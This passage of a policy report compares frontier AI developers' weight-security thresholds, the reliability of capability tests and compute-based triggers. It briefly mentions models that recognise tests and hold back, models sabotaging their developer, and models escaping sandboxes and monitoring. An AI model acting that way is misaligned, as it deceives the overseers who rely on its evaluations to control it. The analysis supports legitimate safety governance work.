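The central logs in Anthropic's plan would partly make up for the gap in ASL-3. The company wants to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour, including by insiders. This would catch some thefts and deter others.

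Critics have objected more to the lost commitment than to the details. Mowshowitz argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to read the policy as binding, even though Anthropic could always revise it. Version 2.2 did reserve the right to change the policy, but its first page called the policy a public commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate protection.

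### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can apply if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It can also apply if AI progress speeds up to double its normal rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Because progress multiplies from year to year, doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain, so a normal year brings a 9x effective scale-up and two normal years bring 9 × 9 = 81x. The threshold is therefore 81x in one year, not 18x. An 18x scale-up in a year would be only about 1.3 times as fast as normal.

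If AI speeds up research but doesn't bring in more chips, and compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach 81x, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the total would be 3 × 9 = 27x, or 1.5 times the normal overall rate. Anthropic gives a similar warning when it distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers.

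The normal rate has two definitions, and progress must be twice as fast as both. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the other is the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If the expected rate is 9x a year but the fastest past rate was 12x, the threshold becomes 144x a year, because two years of progress at 12x multiply to 144x.

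Version 3.4 also clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose models continue to improve 9x a year, but would have improved 3x without AI doing research. AI has then doubled the rate, since 9x is two years of progress at 3x, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The distinction makes less sense for weight security, because a thief gets the same research ability from the stolen model whether or not progress at Anthropic was about to slow.

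The older policy used much bigger numbers for the same basic idea. Anthropic estimated growth of 35x a year by multiplying 4.2x from compute, 2.8x from algorithms and 3x from post-training. Two such years in one would be 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000x. The newer example of 81x leaves out the factor for post-training, so the lower number doesn't mean the threshold is easier to reach. The newer policy also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate instead of an average, which if anything makes the threshold harder to reach.

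A rate of progress describes a whole company, so it doesn't show which weights need protection. Zinner points out that when Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of future models, a document dated one day earlier had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two judgments are consistent, but if the threshold had required SL4, Anthropic would have had to decide whether to apply it to Mythos 5.2, the next model, or every model its researchers use.

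### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping beginners create known biological threats. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, for example by letting an expert develop a new pathogen comparable to the worst known ones.

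Every High model needs the same security controls, whichever field the rating applies to. OpenAI lists encryption, restricted access, continuous monitoring, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, and independent audits. It names no RAND level and no class of attacker beyond "external and internal adversaries". An auditor could check that each control exists, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the controls together should stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Two companies could therefore follow the list faithfully and reach different RAND levels, one SL2 and the other SL3.

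The framework handles timing better. OpenAI must apply these controls to High models during development, and it promises to begin work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework also requires extra protection for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, which could in principle apply before a training run begins.

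In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026). Some training continued in environments that met OpenAI's strictest requirements, while many other tasks stayed paused until engineers could move them there. The new measures isolate programs from the internet and from each other, and reduce the number of accounts with permanent privileges. OpenAI introduced them largely to keep the model from attacking other systems, but a network the model can't escape also makes its weights harder to steal. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI encrypts the model's checkpoints.

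The halt rule is strong because it applies to training, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides what counts as adequate, and in 2025 the company put off writing the Critical standard. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August.

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with the law. It sorts models into three tiers of danger, and the top two tiers in cybersecurity closely match High and Critical. But its protections for unreleased weights, such as encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs, are the same in every tier. OpenAI names this document as its framework under California's SB 53, so the promises about weight security that the state can most easily enforce don't get stricter as models get more dangerous.

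### Google DeepMind, Meta and others

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 ties RAND's security levels directly to model capabilities. It recommends SL2 for a model that gives significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that substantially accelerates AI progress, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any team of AI researchers at Google. Its use of RAND's levels makes it the easiest of the policies to compare with an outside scale, though the levels are recommendations.

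Meta's framework from the same month restricts access rather than specifying which attackers the security must stop. If a model would give significant help with a catastrophic attack, Meta keeps it within a core research team and protects it against hacking. If the model would enable an attack that nobody could otherwise carry out, Meta stops development and limits access to a few experts, with security as strong as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The words "commercially practicable" allow Meta to forgo protections because of their cost, which is a strange condition for the most dangerous models.

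xAI's 2025 framework contains the claim mentioned earlier, that its security can stop motivated thieves who don't work for a state. The claim covers xAI's critical model information in general and isn't tied to any ability. Microsoft's 2025 framework does make the connection, promising protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders for models that pose a high risk.

| Company and ability | Protection for the weights | When it applies | Status |
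|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help for beginners with biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 or better | Continuously, with no stage of training named | Commitment |
| Anthropic: new biological weapons, automated AI research | Roughly SL4 | No stage named | Recommendation to the industry |
| OpenAI: High ability in any of three fields | A list of controls, with no RAND level | During development | Commitment |
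| OpenAI: Critical ability in any of three fields | A standard still to be specified in 2025 | During development, including on a forecast | Commitment to halt until it exists |
| Google DeepMind: biological weapons, cyberattacks | SL2 | Once the model reaches the threshold | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind: faster or fully automated AI research | SL3 or SL4 | Once the model reaches the threshold | Recommendation |
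| Meta: significant help with a catastrophic attack | Access for a core team, and protection against hacking | During development | Commitment |
| xAI: no particular ability | Should stop motivated non-state thieves | Continuously | Description of current security |
| Microsoft: high risk in a tracked field | Should stop most cybercrime groups and insiders | Once the model is rated high-risk | Commitment |

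"Commitment" in the table means a voluntary promise that the company can revise. None of these policies routinely requires a particular security level before a training run starts. OpenAI's rule on forecasts comes closest, but it applies only to Critical abilities.

### Where the policies disagree

The companies largely agree that a model that can help beginners make biological weapons needs extra protection, but they disagree on how much. Google DeepMind's SL2 should stop a lone professional with a small budget. Anthropic's ASL-3 should stop organised criminals and terrorist groups, who are more likely to want such a model or to know somebody who does. Anthropic's choice seems clearly better, since a defence that a criminal gang can beat would not stop some of the people the threshold is about.

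Google DeepMind argues for lower security levels on the grounds that strong security slows research and that one company's security is worth much less to society if other developers don't match it. That might justify stopping short of SL5, but leading companies can reach SL3, so the argument is weak for biology.

The companies disagree more about hacking. OpenAI gives a model rated High for hacking the same security as one rated High for biology, while Google DeepMind recommends SL2. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. In 2025, it listed hacking among the abilities it would keep studying, and suggested that stronger protection might prove unnecessary because defenders can use the same abilities. The omission has made little practical difference so far, because Anthropic's best models already have ASL-3 protection on account of biology. It would matter for a specialised model that was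 very good at hacking but weak at biology. Stealing such a model would help the criminals that ASL-3 is designed to stop.

OpenAI also takes hacking seriously because a model that can break through sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other danger. At the Critical level, OpenAI worries about attacks on its own infrastructure, which might let a thief use one stolen model to steal the next.

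The companies agree more about full automation of AI research than about the capability levels below it. At full automation, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both call for about SL4 security, and OpenAI would halt development. Google DeepMind argues that a thief with enough chips could use such a model to reach much more dangerous capabilities before society had time to adapt. This is a good reason to rank AI research capabilities above biological ones.

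OpenAI's thresholds start much lower than Anthropic's. Its High level for self-improvement is reached when a model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. Its Critical level is much higher than Anthropic's threshold. One way to reach it is to improve models by a full generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. In Anthropic's example, five times the normal rate would be 9^5, or about 59,000x a year, compared with 81x for double the rate. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but a company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still need only OpenAI's High controls.

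Anthropic's older policy also required ASL-3 security at an earlier step, when a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic later explained that the danger at this point was mostly a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it, so the security requirement looks poorly matched to the threat. It was still useful preparation, because a company that waits for full automation before improving its security will have to make the hardest upgrade just when its models are most worth stealing.

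## How reliable capability tests are as a trigger

A capability threshold protects a model's weights only if the company notices when the model reaches it. Tests can miss an ability the model has. Recent models can also all score high on a test, in which case a high score is weak evidence that any of them is dangerous. Most of the recent public evidence on how reliable these tests are comes from Anthropic, and other developers' tests may be better or worse.

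### Where the errors come from

Testers who ask a model for help with a weapon often get refusals, and the scores can make a refusal look like inability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports this problem in expert testing, in trials of how much the model helps people, and in automated tests on known biological weapons. Anthropic therefore took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this didn't change its conclusions, which is plausible. But a thief would have the finished weights and months to fine-tune them, so these scores are closer to a lower limit on what the thief could get from the model.

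Refusals are easy to spot, but a score doesn't show whether testers gave the model too few tokens or poor tools. AISI's cybersecurity results show how much a bigger token budget can raise scores.

Tests also "saturate", meaning they stop distinguishing between models. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on its two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, experts averaged 0.22, while Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, Mythos 5 0.59 and Opus 5 0.55. Under an older version of the same test, Opus 5 had scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 0.56, so updating the test reversed their order. Anthropic regards these differences as meaningless. That is probably right, but it means Anthropic can no longer use the test to rank its best models.

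Tests of AI research have the same problem. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, that model beat the best human results on every automated research task in Anthropic's suite. On one task, speeding up a piece of code, it achieved a 399-fold improvement. Opus 4.6 had achieved 190-fold, less than the older Opus 4.5's 252-fold, so the results weren't very steady even before the suite saturated.

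Anthropic's replacement, CoBench, asks models to diagnose problems that Anthropic staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for "Model 2", a stronger model that Anthropic keeps for internal use. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%, but nobody has such a model to check that figure against. Model 2's gain looks large on CoBench but small on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.

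A harder problem is that many tests measure what a model knows, but the threshold concerns how much it would help someone in practice. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that get past screening at companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may reject some valid designs and accept others that wouldn't work biologically, and it plans to drop the test.

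Exercises with people test more directly how much a model helps. Anthropic and an outside firm gave five teams 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialist teams from the generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results are fairly striking, but five teams is a tiny sample, the participants could only guess how they would have done without the model, and the teams produced plans, not laboratory results.

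Experts also disagree widely. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple searches. Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them forward. A high score from an expert's session may therefore overstate how much the model would help a beginner, and the threshold that led to ASL-3 is about beginners.

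The natural way to measure practical help is to have people do similar work with and without AI. METR (2026) tried this with software developers, but more and more declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who benefit most are presumably the most likely to refuse, which lowers the measured benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It called the result "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit had grown. Refusals should be less of a problem in biology trials with beginners, who don't yet depend on AI for their work, but those trials are slow.

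Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and hold back, in which case its score understates its ability. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That limitation concerns tests of behaviour, but tests of ability could have the same problem.

### Claude Opus 4 and "could not rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protection without having decided that the model needed it. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks for weapons work, including acquiring a virus. It was also better at using tools, and its behaviour in sessions with experts was more concerning. Some outside testers said it performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus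 4, improved more modestly and didn't approach the ASL-3 threshold.

None of this showed that a beginner could make a weapon with Opus 4's help. Anthropic concluded only that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, and said it might return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the weaker protection was enough.

This is a different trigger from proof that a model is dangerous, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has the dangerous ability. The table gives the chance after three different tests.

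| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |
| Weak elicitation | 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |
| Too easy | 99% | 80% | 35% | 2% |

A model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and 40% of dangerous models fail the test, so the probability that a model is dangerous and fails is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. The probability that it is harmless and fails is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. The chance that a failing model is dangerous is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.665), or about 15%.

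A company that waits for proof of danger might strengthen security only if the chance of danger is at least 80%, while one that wants danger ruled out might do so whenever the chance is above 5%. The choice between these rules matters most when the tests are bad. Both companies would respond the same way to either result of the good test, but they would disagree if the model failed a weakly elicited test (a 15% chance of danger) or passed one that was too easy (35%).

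The rules also give developers different incentives. If strong security is required only when tests show that a model is dangerous, a developer that wants to avoid the expense has an incentive to test half-heartedly. If strong security is required unless tests rule danger out, the developer can avoid the expense only by running a good test that the model fails. It could still exaggerate the quality of the test, but outsiders can at least dispute that claim.

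The probability of danger that justifies strong security depends on the stakes. Strong security is worth having if p × H is greater than c, where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, H is the expected harm that the security would prevent if it is, and c is the cost of the security. If H is 20 times c, the company should adopt strong security whenever p is above 5%. Nobody knows the ratio of H to c for a frontier model, but stolen weights can't be recovered, so a rule that requires proof of danger is hard to defend.

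The drawback of a "cannot rule out" rule is that it may never stop applying. More than fifteen months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help beginners, and treated it as if it could. Once the tests saturate, the rule becomes a permanent requirement for every new frontier model. This is tolerable at ASL-3, whose protections Anthropic has already built, but would be much harder to accept at SL5.

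Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 was much easier because the company had prepared for it. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, which showed some improvement on the weapons-related tasks, Anthropic decided to strengthen protection for its next top model whether or not testing had shown a need. It had already published its security plans in October 2024, when many of the measures were in place. Anthropic therefore used the Opus 4 tests only to decide whether to activate measures it had mostly built. If the same results had come in when those measures were still a year from completion, the company would have been under far more pressure to find Opus 4 harmless.

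### The automated-research threshold in 2026

Anthropic's judgments about automated research became less certain during 2026, and then reversed within two days in November.

| Date in 2026 | What the judgment covered | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Claude Opus 4.6, under the old threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher | Not met, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| April | Mythos Preview | Not met, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
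| 14 August | Anthropic's models as of 15 July | Not met; progress less than twice as fast as before |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Not met |
| 5 November | METR's view of the models as of 15 July | Plausibly met |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's expected progress | Met |

In February, Anthropic admitted that ruling out the old threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its evidence included a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research part of that month's risk report and found that it didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.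 METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests.

By August Anthropic had better evidence but was less confident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the rating stayed at "low" even though the best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic relied heavily on its rate of progress instead. It publicly put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but that Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

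METR's November review drew on that private version to arrive at the figure of 1.97 mentioned earlier. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The disagreement looks smaller given Zinner's report that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold by 15 July.

In a separate assessment, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed by October, though the team said a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, and they ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

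Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who can test only public models would therefore notice later than the company that the threshold is approaching.

Asking staff how much AI helps them doesn't settle the matter either. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. By Cotra's reasoning, this could be compatible with overall progress only twice as fast. If compute grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If progress in methods depends equally on researchers' work and computing power for experiments, growing with the square root of each, researchers would have to work four to nine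 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out. That is close to the 12 from the polls, but both numbers are very rough, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress, which its policy allows. Zinner compared the filing with earlier versions. On 26 October Anthropic had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. In the 10 November version, it also removed the statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

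Acting on expectations is the right approach for security, but outsiders can't check those expectations. The material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't identify the models it refers to or specify how much faster progress is expected to become.

The determination didn't raise the level of security that Anthropic must provide. Anthropic's policy plans for security research and central logs by this point, which could eventually make theft harder. In August, however, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to completing everything it had planned, and complained that protection of the weights was "still stuck at ASL-3". Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. The same forecasts may have contributed to the delay to pretraining announced on 30 November.

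### The developer as its own judge

A developer chooses its own tests, sets the scores that count as alarming, interprets mixed results, and can change the threshold or the security standard. Anthropic has made such changes at awkward moments, and it gave a reason each time.

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 and activated the standard. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak was a more likely route to mass misuse than theft. That is fair for beginners who have no means of stealing the weights, but less convincing for a well-placed employee who publishes them, since this would give everyone a model without safeguards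 at once.

The timing could be innocent. A company about to certify that it meets a standard has to read the wording closely, and may find that the wording requires something the company never meant to promise. It may also find that it can't meet the standard. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but either way the change made it easier for Anthropic to declare the standard met.

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, two weeks after saying that the threshold for entry-level research was becoming hard to rule out. The new policy dropped that threshold, along with the requirement for at least ASL-4 security once AI dramatically accelerated progress. About eight and a half months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its revised version of the acceleration threshold. As described earlier, the company's reasons for the rewrite were ambiguous thresholds and competition. But the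 "cannot rule out" standard was meant to handle ambiguity near a threshold, and here Anthropic responded to that ambiguity by changing the rule.

Not every revision loosened the policy. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and it split its research threshold into two levels. It also applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 when it could have argued that the evidence was inconclusive, and it let METR publish a fairly unflattering review. Anthropic seems to take precautions readily when they are manageable and to reconsider a rule when following it would be too burdensome, which explains these decisions better than if it only wanted to escape its own rules.

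Mowshowitz expects much the same from all the leading developers. He thinks they will change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and will treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed the threshold even when it technically hasn't. He thinks their recent decisions have been mostly good, but still wants companies to honour thresholds that seem silly at the time, because a company in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why a result shouldn't count. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax a rule, since otherwise nobody would dare write a strict one.

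Outside review helps with some of this. METR caught the miscounted survey answer, and its access to the private August report revealed how close the estimate was to two. But the developer controls the terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, although it did neither. METR warned in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its practices wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the process.

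Reviewers also can do little about a standard that changes before they apply it. To address this, a company could let stricter rules take effect immediately but delay looser ones until it has assessed its next major model. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to judge its security for Opus 4 by the older wording on insiders, and meet that standard or publicly admit that it didn't.

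## Two training runs under all four triggers

All four triggers tend to give the same result for a very large training run and different results for a small, efficient one. Two invented runs illustrate this, each compared with an invented reference model. The reference model's developer trained it with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and keeps it at SL3 because tests couldn't rule out that it would help beginners make a known biological weapon. Weaker models get SL2, and a model that could help experts design new weapons would need SL4. The largest known run in this example used 10^27 FLOP.

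Run A uses 7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 3.5 times the reference model's compute, and its methods are three times as efficient. Its effective compute is therefore 3.5 × 3 = 10.5 times the reference model's, slightly more than the 9x that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives for a normal year.

Run B uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to distil a student that performs as well as the reference model. The teacher is a larger model that the same company trained and never released, which Pistillo and Villalobos call an "Incognito" model. The total includes the compute used to generate the teacher's text, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

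Run B is an extreme case, because it matches the reference model with a twenty-fifth of the compute. If its methods are otherwise as good as Run A's, distillation must reduce the compute needed by a further factor of 8.3. That is near the top of the range Pistillo and Villalobos estimate, and far above the 2.5-fold saving in one experiment they plot.

### What each trigger requires

The rules in this example are simple:

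- Raw compute: SL3 above 10^26 FLOP.
- Effective compute: SL3 from 1x the reference model and SL4 from 6x, the size of Anthropic's old safety buffer.
- Frontier margin: SL3 for any run within a factor of ten of the largest.
- Capability tests: whichever level the results call for.

Both models start at SL2 unless a trigger requires more. Run A pretrains for sixteen weeks, and its test results arrive eight weeks later.

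| Trigger | Run | Before training | Halfway | After testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | A | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Raw compute | B | SL2 | SL2 | SL2 |
| Effective compute | A | SL4, on a forecast of 10.5x | SL3, on a measured 5.25x | SL4 |
| Effective compute | B | SL2 or SL3, depending on the forecast | SL2, on about 0.5x | SL3 |
| Frontier margin | A | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Frontier margin | B | SL2 | SL2 | SL2 |
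| Capability tests | A | Nothing to test | A high score is a warning, a low one means little | SL3, or SL4 if tests can't rule out help with new weapons |
| Capability tests | B | Nothing to test | As for Run A | SL3 |

The raw compute trigger gives Run A the same protection as the reference model, although Run A has 10.5 times as much effective compute. It misses Run B, as do the legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A developer could also train a dangerous model with less than 10^26 FLOP without using a teacher model. If it stopped Run A at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the model would still have about 1.5 times the reference model's effective compute.

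The effective-compute trigger eventually classifies both runs correctly, but its halfway reading for Run A is too low. Run A passes the 6x threshold on day 64, eight days after the halfway point, and nobody can build SL4 in eight days. The decision to build it therefore has to rest on the forecast. Run A's forecast is fairly robust, since an efficiency gain of two would give 7x and a gain of five would give 17.5x, both above the threshold.

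The forecast for Run B depends on the developer's method. Multiplying the planned compute by an ordinary threefold gain gives 0.12x, which leads the developer to choose SL2. Basing the forecast on the model the student is supposed to match gives 1x, which leads it to choose SL3. The developer would hardly have time for a halfway check, because Run B would take only about 31 hours on Run A's chips.

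Run B's compute is 1/125 of the largest run's, far outside a tenfold margin. A margin in effective compute would work better, but not reliably. If the largest run used the reference model's methods, it has 5x the reference model's effective compute, and Run B is inside the margin. Once Run A finishes, the frontier rises to 10.5x and Run B falls just outside the margin, although its weights are as useful to a thief as before.

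Capability tests produce good results, but very late. Run A's checkpoints match the reference model's effective compute on day 11, and the test results arrive on day 168. A company that relied on tests alone would leave those checkpoints at SL2 for the 157 days in between.

### Scoring the triggers

| Trigger | Measurement | Prediction | Resistance to gaming | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Good: outsiders can check it from records | Poor: misses Run B | Fair: the teacher's training doesn't count | Good: known before training |
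| Effective compute | Fair: depends on the baseline and the tests | Fair: right about both runs, but only for average ability | Fair: the developer chooses the baseline | Fair: a forecast first, then measurements |
| Frontier margin, by compute | Poor: rivals keep their figures secret | Poor: misses Run B and changes when rivals train | Poor: a high guess about rivals removes the duty | Fair: known before training, but the line moves |
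| Capability tests | Poor: experts disagree and tests saturate | Good: closest to the harm | Poor: the developer chooses the tests and the effort | Poor: needs trained weights |

Heim and Koessler made a similar comparison in 2024 and rated raw compute higher on resistance to gaming than this report does. They argued that a developer using a given method can't cut compute without losing capability, and they treated better algorithms as natural progress instead of evasion. Their argument holds for Run A. In Run B, however, the developer moves compute into a model that the count leaves out, so raw compute scores only "fair" here.

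They also thought effective compute was only as good a guide to risk as the performance measure behind it. They recommended that companies use it internally, for example to decide which checkpoints to test, but advised regulators against using it. The two runs support treating companies and regulators differently. A company could understate effective compute by a factor of two without falsifying any data. Run A would then fall to 5.25x and drop from SL4 to SL3, and Run B would fall to 0.5x and drop from SL3 to SL2. An outside regulator would have trouble proving either figure wrong.

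People want to combine triggers mainly because none of them scores well on everything and because raw compute and capability tests have nearly opposite strengths.

### Compute as a first filter

The most popular combination uses training compute to decide which models to examine and capability tests to decide what protection they need. Heim and Koessler justify it by arguing that a crude measure should lead to requirements that are cheap and easy to reverse, while a more accurate measure can justify expensive ones. They point out that other regulators already work this way, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before doing a full ecological risk assessment.

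Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds on grounds of cost. Without a filter, developers would have to run slow, expensive tests for dangerous abilities on thousands of models that almost certainly don't need them. The largest companies could afford this, but many start-ups couldn't. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. It says that regulators shouldn't use compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as a cheap first filter.

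The weakness of a 10^26 compute filter is that nobody tests the models below it. Run B therefore never reaches the tests that would have caught it, however good those tests are. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that existing compute thresholds ignore inference, but still considers them a useful pre-screen.

The filter flags Run A before training starts, but if it leads only to testing, the weights stay at SL2 until day 168. Heim and Koessler would let the filter also require precautionary security, so Run A could get SL3 from the first day. SL4 is harder to justify by their principle, because it is neither cheap nor easy to reverse. However, they accept stricter requirements when a compute threshold is high enough to affect only a few rich companies, and a company that can afford Run A is probably one of them.

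*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for sorting AI systems into tiers of access, combines the measures differently. It gives each system the highest tier that any of its four criteria indicates. Compute sets "a floor, not a ceiling", so a system trained with little compute still goes into a higher tier if its test results indicate one.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the compute filter flags 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, the tests flag 95% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, and the filter's errors are independent of the tests' errors.

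| Rule for strong protection | Dangerous models protected | Harmless models burdened |
|---|---|---|
| Both the filter and the tests flag the model | 85.5% | 1.5% |
| Either one flags it | 99.5% | 33.5% |

For weight security, the second rule looks better because missing a dangerous model is the worse error. It would require SL3 for Run B, but only if someone tests Run B, and the filter was supposed to avoid the burden of such testing.

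A benchmark that costs little to run could solve most of this problem. A model would get full tests if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP or it scored at least as well as the reference model on a set of automated questions. Run B would then get full tests because of its score. Transformer accepts a rule like this and calls it "a bit of a fudge". That is fair, because a developer could choose favourable questions or hold the score down, but the rule is still much better than not examining Run B at all.

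*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reverses the roles of compute and tests. It proposes pausing training at a compute threshold, because tests can't find dangers that nobody has thought of. Broad capability tests would then be used to update the threshold. If security worked this way with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Run A would get strong protection whatever its test results. Run B would get none, although the regulator would learn from testing it that the threshold was too high.

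To catch Run B by changing the threshold, the regulator would have to lower it to less than 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of what the reference model used. That would also cover many ordinary models whose developers had no strong teacher and got much less ability from the same compute. Changing how the rule counts would be more precise. If the rule required every student model to have the same protection as its teacher, it would cover Run B without covering those other models.

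### A forecast first, then tests

A company could instead forecast what a run will produce, set its security to match before training starts, and adjust the level when test results arrive. This suits the long lead times better than setting security only after measurements are available. Anthropic followed the same order when it delayed pretraining in November 2026. It had none of the next models to test when it decided that it needed better security.

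The main objection is that the forecasts are bad. Heim and Koessler called attempts to predict capabilities "highly unreliable", partly because forecasters disagreed so much. Anthropic had the same trouble with its 6x buffer.

A security forecast only has to predict the right security level, though. Run A's forecast could be too high by 70% and the run would still pass 6x. The decision is harder when the forecast is closer to the threshold. If a company forecasts 5x and could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be anywhere from 2.5x to 10x. A company that took theft seriously would prepare SL4 for that run too, even though this would sometimes waste a lot of money.

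The forecast for Run B should start from the teacher and the reference model, which the student is meant to match. A formula based on past efficiency trends would put Run B at SL2, which is a good reason not to use such formulas for distilled models. A company that plans to reproduce the reference model's abilities already has that model's test results, and these are better evidence than most companies have before a run.

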